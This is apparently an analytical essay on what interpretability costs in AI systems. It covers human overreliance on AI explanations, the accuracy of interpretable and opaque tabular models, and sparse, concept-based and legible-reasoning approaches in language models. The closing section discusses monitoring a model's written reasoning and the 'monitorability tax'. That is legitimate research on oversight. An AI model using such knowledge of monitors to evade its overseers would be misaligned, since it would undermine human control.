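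Explanations that highlighted reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people found most of its mistakes obvious. On the reviews, explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

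The team also tried showing arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then accepted its uncertain advice less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve.

### When checking is worth the effort

It is tempting to conclude that people are simply too lazy or too trusting to use explanations. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that people were weighing costs against benefits. Checking an explanation often takes about as much work as doing the task. In a simplified form, a person should check the AI's answer when:

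effort of checking < (1 − p) × value of a right answer

If a right answer earns 50 cents and a check always leads to the right answer, checking an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth up to 10 cents of effort. Checking one that is right 99 per cent of the time is worth only half a cent. A worker who stops checking a very accurate system may be making a sensible choice, even though some errors will get through.

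Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI's accuracy was usually 80 per cent. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no difference on small mazes, presumably because people could easily find the exit themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce overreliance at any maze size, because following them took a lot of effort. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

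Fok and Weld argue that, for decisions in general, explanations help people to the extent that they make an AI's answer easier to check. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

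The same form of explanation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia answers the question. If someone asks whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough to tell, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

An explanation can also be checkable without being faithful. A mathematician may guess a result and only later find a proof. A colleague can use the proof to check the result, even though it does not describe how the mathematician arrived at the guess. Conversely, a list of the weights in a large linear model describes exactly what the model did but is little use for deciding whether the answer is right.

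### Experiments with language models

This distinction matters more with language models because they explain their answers fluently and often without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

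Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these occurred naturally, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious.

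Palod and colleagues tested a harder case, in which people could not easily verify the answer. Their 125 participants had finished high school and judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
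| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and argument in its favour | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't quite support this, since the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument fits their description better. Giving both sides looks most promising, but each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

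If checkability matters, splitting a model's reasoning into steps that people can verify one by one should help. Schröppel (2026) tested this in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Eighty people checked a language model's answers to mathematical word problems, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw ordinary reasoning, while the other saw self-contained steps with links between them. Participants could point out a mistake, and the model would redo the work from there.

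People rated the new format more useful and easier to use, but it did not help them judge the answers. They were right 62 per cent of the time with it and 68 per cent with ordinary reasoning, which was not a statistically significant difference. The steps made the text about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit. Likewise, in the maze results, an explanation that took work to follow did not help.

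### Which kind of help suits which work

None of these experiments observed people doing their own jobs, so applying the results to workplaces involves some guesswork. They do suggest that the right kind of help depends on whether the worker can check the answer before acting on it.

In legal research, programming or patent examination, workers can often check the software's output themselves. Sources, quoted passages and test results should help them do this more than an explanation of how the model works. They still need to know the subject, and their checks may catch only one kind of error. For example, a patent examiner can recognize an irrelevant document in the search results but can't see a relevant one that the software missed.

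Lending and medical prognosis are different because nobody knows the right answer when the decision is made. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, and no explanation could have helped a loan officer tell them apart. Fok and Weld therefore object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts following advice that turns out wrong as a mistake. They would ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew. To judge that, a loan officer needs to know where the system tends to fail.

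This makes predictability valuable. A new version of a model may be more accurate overall but less predictable, because it makes mistakes on cases where users had rightly learned to trust the old one. Fazelpour points out that developers can prevent this by releasing only updates that behave in familiar ways. Such a model may be less accurate by itself, but users may make better decisions with it. The flat-pricing experiments are a reason not to assume that decisions improve whenever a model is easier to understand.

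Faithful explanations matter most to people who have to judge the system itself. An auditor, a developer looking for hidden flaws, or an employee explaining an automated refusal needs to know what the model actually did. The case for inherently interpretable models is strongest here, because an explanation produced separately from the model can be convincing but false.

Control helps workers only under certain conditions. Everyone who priced flats could override the model, and most would have done better by overriding it less. Control is more useful when a worker can spot an error or wants something different from what the designers assumed, like the teacher who accepts late coursework. Stopping an agent that is about to delete the wrong files takes even less understanding, but someone has to notice in time.

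The second premise is therefore too broad. Many tools can make workers more capable without being readable, as long as workers can check the output or learn where it tends to be wrong. This also narrows the third premise. Adding sources to an answer doesn't restrict the model that produced it, so any loss of accuracy from interpretability should occur mainly where the model itself has to be readable.

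## Whether interpretable prediction models are less accurate

Lenders, hospitals and courts keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. Models that predict an outcome from such a row are good for testing the third premise, that interpretability reduces performance, because researchers have spent decades building both interpretable and opaque models for the same tables. Performance here means accuracy on new cases unless otherwise stated.

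### The formal claim

Suppose a developer can choose any model from a set H, and a training program picks the one with the lowest loss on past cases. The developer then adds a requirement, for example that the model must fit on one page. That leaves a smaller set, C, which lies entirely inside H. Fazelpour expresses the trade-off as an inequality:

lowest loss in C ≥ lowest loss in H

Requiring a prediction model to be interpretable can leave the best possible fit to the training data unchanged or make it worse, but can't improve it. This is true of any requirement, because every model that meets it was already available without it.

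However, the inequality allows the two losses to be equal. Fazelpour defines a set of accurate models, whose loss is within a small margin of the best. A requirement noticeably increases the loss only if none of those models meets it.

The inequality also doesn't determine how accurate the chosen model will be on new cases. A flexible model can overfit, which means fitting accidents in the training data, such as all four borrowers with a certain postcode and birth month having defaulted. Suppose the model chosen from H gets 2 per cent of past cases and 14 per cent of new ones wrong, while the one-page model gets 9 per cent and 12 per cent wrong. The inequality holds, but the one-page model is the better one to use. The best model in H for new cases must be at least as good as the best in C, but a training program has to choose using limited data, and it can choose a worse model from a larger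 set.

### Breiman's forests and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He complained that academic statisticians relied on simple equations and rarely tested them on new data. He preferred algorithms that predicted well, and accepted that people would struggle to understand them. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

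Breiman's main evidence compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability. After he showed Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials, in which one question singled out a particular district, he overheard one judge tell another that this confirmed a suspicion. But he gave trees only a B for prediction. A random forest builds perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness, and predicts whatever most of them predict. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

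Forests made fewer errors on all ten of his datasets, including these five:

| Data | Forest: new cases wrong | Single tree: new cases wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the trade-off's most prominent critic, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that complicated models are often no better than simple ones when the data is a table with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and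 false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved accuracy significantly.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a team could use a readable model to clean the data and then train an opaque one on the cleaned data. Still, the most accurate models Rudin's team found were small and readable.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), a later reply to Breiman, points out that his single trees all came from CART, a program from 1984. CART picks one question at a time by rules of thumb and never checks whether a different tree would be better overall, so its results can't rule out an accurate small tree. Computers can now search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes.

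Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, offered a counterexample in his comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

### Why noisy data may favour simple models

Rudin thinks the two sides were looking at different kinds of problems. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a good enough model could label every photograph correctly. But in a table of borrowers, such as Fok and Weld's loan applicants, two people with identical rows may not both repay. Rudin calls the second kind of problem noisy and expects complicated models to have little advantage there.

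Breiman's own figures partly support this. The forest greatly reduced errors on letters and digits, where there is a right answer, but lowered the error rate on diabetes by only about one percentage point. The glass data fit less well, because the forest was much better even though both methods made many errors.

The theory behind Rudin's view builds on another of Breiman's ideas. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With 30 columns, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a formula, and many of those formulas may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f for which:

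loss of f ≤ lowest loss + θ

The analyst chooses the margin θ. If the best model gets 20 per cent of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21 per cent or less. This is the same idea as Fazelpour's set of accurate models. A larger set is more likely to contain a readable model.

A small calculation shows why noise should enlarge the set. Suppose chance reverses a share ρ of yes-or-no outcomes. A model with error e on the original outcomes will then have:

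error with noise = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

If ρ is 20 per cent, models with error rates of 5 and 10 per cent have measured error rates of 23 and 26 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. Measured errors also become less reliable. With 1,000 test cases, the typical chance variation in the better model's measured error grows from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noisy data can lead analysts to simpler models. Complicated models start to fit the noise, so their accuracy drops on cases held back from training. A careful analyst notices this and switches to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower tree. Among simpler types, a larger share of the possible models come close to the best one, so there may well be an even simpler model that is just as good. In their experiments,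 as they added noise, the best depth for a tree fell, and across 19 datasets the share of good models was larger for simpler types.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments, so a noisy table of data doesn't guarantee an accurate simple model. They suggest an easy way to check whether to look for one, which is to run several very different algorithms on the table. If these do about equally well, the table's Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, is probably large.

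Noise also depends on which variables the data includes. Breiman described it as the effect of variables that nobody measured. If a lender adds years of bank transactions to its data, some of what was noise may become predictable, perhaps only with a complicated model.

### How to read an additive model

By simple models, Breiman seems to have meant mainly linear equations and CART trees. Rudin also includes additive models, which give each column its own contribution and add them up:

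score = f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + f₃(next column) + …

In the simplest version, each factor adds or subtracts a few points. Rudin reproduces a scoring system, built by a machine learning program, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, one for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or over.

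A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, a risk of 26.9 per cent. A reader can see that age accounts for the whole difference and can argue about whether it should.

More flexible additive models replace the points with curves. A linear equation must add or subtract the same amount for every year of age, whereas a curve can show the risk of reoffending falling and then leveling off. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft researchers developed, learns such curves and can add terms for pairs of columns, to capture effects such as two drugs being safe separately but dangerous together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy if the outcome depends on many columns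 in combination.

Additive models can also be harder to interpret than they look. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) warns that different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If nearly every patient with a certain disease takes the same drug, the model could attribute their extra risk to the disease or to the drug. Its curves would seem to show which one is responsible, even though the data do not establish this.

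### Three rules and a commercial score

The most famous comparison between a readable model and a commercial product comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and it takes more than 130 factors into account. A program called CORELS searched court data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules. It found this one, in which the first rule that fits a person applies:

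- A man aged 18 to 20: predict an arrest within two years.
- Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: predict an arrest.
- Anyone with more than three prior offences: predict an arrest.
- Everyone else: predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of right and wrong predictions on the Broward County data. The list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

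This is good evidence that the courts did not need COMPAS for its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison is therefore between a public model and a secret one. The two models could also be equally accurate without either predicting well enough to help decide whether someone stays in jail.

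### What recent benchmarks found

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, rather than on data from one county or company. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were the most accurate on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number. Linear models were among the least accurate. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no tasks, EBMs had a slight lead, but most methods' results overlapped.

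A study that uses linear regression to represent all readable models will therefore tend to exaggerate the trade-off, at least when predicting numbers. Billa and colleagues found that methods searching for very small models took much longer to train. They did not test opaque models, so they could not measure the trade-off itself.

Boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, have long been the opaque models that set the standard for accuracy on tabular data. They add trees one at a time, training each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), which proposes improvements to explainable boosting machines (EBMs), describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests.

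Pretrained tabular models now compete strongly with boosted trees. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network trained on many artificial tables. A user gives it past cases together with new ones, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training (*TLRD*, 2026).

These pretrained models have a small but fairly consistent lead over boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) reports average accuracies of about 85 to 88 per cent for pretrained models and 83 to 86 per cent for boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and XGBoost 0.828. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a newer version, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers by default risk better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan datasets and predicted the size of losses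 better on 6 of 7.

The credit results count against part of Rudin's case. In 2025 she wrote that very complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Loan default is a noisy problem, and credit scoring is one of her examples. A neural network now outperforms the strongest conventional method on almost every loan-default dataset.

All of these figures compare one opaque model with another. If EBMs match boosted trees, readable models are probably two to four points less accurate on average than the best opaque ones. This estimate is rough because the comparisons used different tables. Two to four points would mean 20 to 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 loan decisions, which a large lender would care about. The gap on any particular table could be larger or zero, and a lender can measure it by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same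 held-back cases.

### An accurate pattern that could have killed patients

Accuracy on held-back cases can be misleading. The standard example is in Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

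The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

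Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pairwise interaction terms on pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried, and its graph for asthma showed the same problem. A doctor could correct or delete that graph without changing the rest of the model.

Readability helped here because someone who knew about asthma looked at the model. A less familiar error might have gone unnoticed. Correcting the asthma graph would also make the model less accurate on held-out records, because the asthma patients in those records did survive more often.

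### When a less accurate model makes better decisions

Many writers treat the formal trade-off as a conflict between values. Fazelpour quotes Babic and colleagues, who call lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness" when hospitals allocate scarce resources. London, a philosopher, argues that in medicine accuracy matters more than explanation. Fazelpour objects to both views' assumption that a less accurate model leads to less accurate decisions.

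One reason is that the outcome in the table may be a poor substitute for the outcome people care about. The pneumonia records showed who died after the usual treatment, but doctors needed to know who would die if sent home. Fazelpour's own example is an algorithm that used spending on a patient's health care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. Predicting spending more accurately would not necessarily have identified more of the people who were ill.

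Another reason is that a slightly less accurate model may suit its users better, which is also the reason for training models for a team's result. According to Fazelpour, London neglects this by overlooking how doctors use such models in practice.

Fazelpour also cites a study in which people lost trust in a prediction when they saw that it came from a simple decision tree. Giving up accuracy to use that tree would therefore not have increased their trust.

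Fazelpour does not deny that values sometimes conflict, and the argument shows only that giving up some accuracy in a model can improve decisions. We need evidence to know whether it does so in a particular workplace. The flat-pricing experiments are discouraging, because people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its largest error. Specialists who inspect a model before anyone uses it are better placed to correct its errors. A doctor who notices that the asthma graph slopes the wrong way has time to ask why, and needs to correct it only once.

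## What interpretability costs in large language models

Doctors could correct the asthma graph in the pneumonia model because the hospital records had a column for asthma. Text has no such columns, and a language model instead receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) whose effects depend on one another. An additive model that scored each word separately would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same total.

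Rudin's case for simple models also relies on noise, which leaves many models with nearly the same accuracy, some of them small enough to read. Language offers less room for this because larger models keep predicting better. Developers usually measure their predictions by the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 10 per cent less probability. Madsen and colleagues build language models with named concepts inside them. In their experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) cut the loss of the best ordinary model by about 13 per cent. A model that fits on one page would perform far worse than the best model.

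Many large models with different internal workings reach the same loss. Rudin sees this variety as a chance to find a readable model, but Madsen and colleagues see it as a problem because two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. They propose deciding before training what the explanation will consist of.

Developers have tried to make language models easier to interpret by removing most of their connections, building in named concepts, and having them write out their reasoning clearly. The drawbacks of these methods are measured in different units, so no single figure can rank them.

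### Removing most of the connections

A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one unit of a neural network affects another. Ordinary language models are dense, meaning each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI whose weights are nearly all zero, so a person has far fewer connections to trace.

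The method adds a step to ordinary training. After each small adjustment to the weights, the training program keeps only the largest ones in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the program gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The models resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but were trained only on Python code.

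The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different code to add to each.

For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which the researchers call a circuit. The program removed a unit by freezing it at its average value, so it no longer responded to the input. It kept removing units as long as the loss on the task stayed at or below 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The researchers then counted the remaining connections. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with about the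 same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another records which kind it is. A later part of the network finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits, but it did much worse when they removed the circuits.

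Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description alone, because the test could have shown the description to be wrong.

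The main cost is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If compute were the only expense, a model that cost $1 million to train in dense form would cost $100 million to $1 billion in sparse form.

Hardware is part of the reason. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered weights do not form solid blocks, so the chip has to either multiply many zeros or use its slower circuits. Better software and training methods could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that even hardware designed for sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones.

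Interpreting a model also takes labour. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. At that rate, 1,000 equally simple behaviours would take one person about four years.

The trade-off between capability and interpretability is clearest in models of a fixed total size. Removing more weights shrinks the circuits but increases the loss. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and lower loss, because there are more possible places for the connections. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost capability with a bigger model, but Gao and colleagues could not easily keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the largest language models have.

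Individual parts of a small circuit may also be hard to understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered when the token was "import" or "from".

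They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. A rule that applied to more than half of the text failed automatically.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
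| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in either sparse model still had none. Some of these weights may have meanings that the method missed, because its rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to broader features, such as whether a phrase describes a person. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

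The main aim of OpenAI's sparse-model work, according to the lead author's summary (leogao, 2025), is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of 2020's GPT-3. Researchers could study it for patterns that also occur in larger models. Nobody at OpenAI proposes to sell sparse models as a replacement for ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the computation required by training sparse models more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

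Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second. They trained a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The dense model keeps its speed and accuracy, but the explanation is only as good as the match between the two models, which brings back the problem of faithfulness.

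### Building in named concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs leave most of the network dense and change the step just before the output. There, a concept layer makes the score for each possible token the sum described earlier, of named concepts and a remainder. In full, that sum has a third part, concepts without names:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts during training, and the remainder is whatever neither the named nor the unnamed concepts capture. The dense network still calculates which concepts are present, and the layer doesn't show how. This method is much more efficient than using sparse weights, partly because it makes much less of the computation readable.

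The columns of a table already have names, but Guide Labs found no suitable list of concepts for text and had to make one. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage. Sorting and merging about 500 million tags produced 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The concept layer accounts for about 4 per cent of the 8 billion parameters in the finished model, Steerling-8B. In the smallest test model, which had a main network of about 10 million parameters, the share was 89 per cent. The share falls as models get larger because the concept layer grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the main network grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues expect it to drop below 1 per cent in the largest models.

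That forecast assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions. Steerling uses two sets of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, so a million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Guide Labs already compresses the unnamed concepts and could perhaps compress the named ones too, but it would have to check how that affected their meaning.

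### What the scaling study measured

To see how the cost changes with size, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer at several compute budgets. They used two designs. Autoregressive models, the usual kind, generate text one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion models, which include Steerling, start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. For each design, the researchers found the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a curve:

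lowest loss = a × compute^(−b)

A larger b means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Design | b without concepts | b with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without and with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 | 13% and 15% |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 11% and 15% |

Madsen and colleagues describe the result as a "small, fixed" offset and conclude that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. But the offset is in the fitted exponents, and a fixed difference between exponents does not produce a fixed difference in loss. Taken literally, the curves imply that the concept models eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

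That is unlikely, and Madsen and colleagues give a good reason why. The smallest concept models use most of their parameters for the concept layer, so they perform unusually badly for their size. This handicap shrinks as the models grow, so the loss seems to fall faster than it would if the concept layer were always proportional to the model's size.

A second fit, which estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, gives a similarly odd result. For the autoregressive design, the estimate drops from 1.86 to 1.19 nats when the concept layer is added. This remaining loss is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is, which does not depend on the model. The lower value probably comes from fitting a curve to a few small models, and its margin of error is wide.

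The study also covers less than the three orders of magnitude of compute that Madsen and colleagues refer to. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50 rather than 1,000. Steerling used far more, 7.6 × 10²² operations, and its loss of 2.72 nats was close to the 2.61 that the second fit had predicted. But this only tests whether small concept models predict the loss of a large one. Measuring how much interpretability reduces performance at that size would take an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same compute.

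### How good the finished model is

Guide Labs instead compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, about 11 per cent lower than the other models' average of 57.8. This is close to the "within 10%" that the company reports. Steerling beat Meta's Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model, but OLMo 2, the best of the six, scored 67.3.

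The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so some of the gap probably has nothing to do with interpretability. Guide Labs also made mistakes that could have hurt an ordinary model too. Its training data had too little mathematics and code, and for much of the run the training program blanked out so many words that the model had little context to learn from. An extra round of training repaired much of the damage. But a comparison with weak or old models can make the performance lost to interpretability look smaller than it is.

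The gap was wider for the version of Steerling that Guide Labs trained to follow instructions, the kind of model most workers would use. It averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, about 26 per cent below the 45.4 per cent average of five similar models. The developers of those models may have had better methods for this stage of training, but the "within 10%" figure does not apply to this version of Steerling.

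In a more revealing test, Guide Labs removed the remainder from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to come from named or unnamed concepts. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, fell from about 36 per cent to 31. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues decided to keep the remainder. Steerling's small loss in performance therefore buys only a partial explanation of its predictions, and a complete explanation would reduce performance further.

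By the company's measure, about 88 per cent of the score in Steerling passes through the concept layer. That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it does not show how much of an answer a user could trace to labels written in advance. To check whether the model had relied on someone's gender, for example, an auditor would also need to know what the unnamed concepts contain.

Controlling the model through its concepts also lowers the quality of its writing. Before the extra training, turning up a concept made it more prominent in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). The extra training, which included practice in responding to such changes, raised prominence to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. In a smaller test, adding that practice to an otherwise identical run improved both scores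 and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

The study's compute figures leave out the labelling. Running the labelling model over the whole corpus would take only about 2 per cent as much compute as training Steerling, on the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. Designing and checking the concept list would take additional work, and a hospital or law firm might need a more specialised list.

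Guide Labs sells access to Steerling through a product called Clarity, so it benefits from the conclusion that interpretability sacrifices little performance. It also published the failed experiments and weak scores that let readers question that conclusion. Nobody has yet tested a concept layer in a model as large as the leading ones, which use far more compute than Steerling did.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

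Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text without changing the network, but they lose some performance if they choose reasoning that is easy to follow over reasoning that produces the best answers.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured this trade-off on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded it for solutions that a smaller model could verify, people checked them more accurately, but the model got fewer problems right than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

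In December 2025, another OpenAI team described a different trade-off in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Longer reasoning generally made it easier for an observer to detect what a model was doing. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. The smaller model would need more compute for each answer, which the team called the monitorability tax.

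A smaller model can use more computation than a larger one if it needs more tokens to do equally well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens uses 200 trillion operations. A model with 40 billion parameters that needs 5,000 tokens to do equally well uses 400 trillion. The user may also wait longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

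Unlike the cost of sparse training, this cost arises separately for each question, so a company could use the smaller model for decisions that someone will review and the larger one for routine work. Paying twice as much for an answer may be trivial when a lawyer would spend an hour checking it, but it may be a serious expense for a service that answers millions of simple questions.

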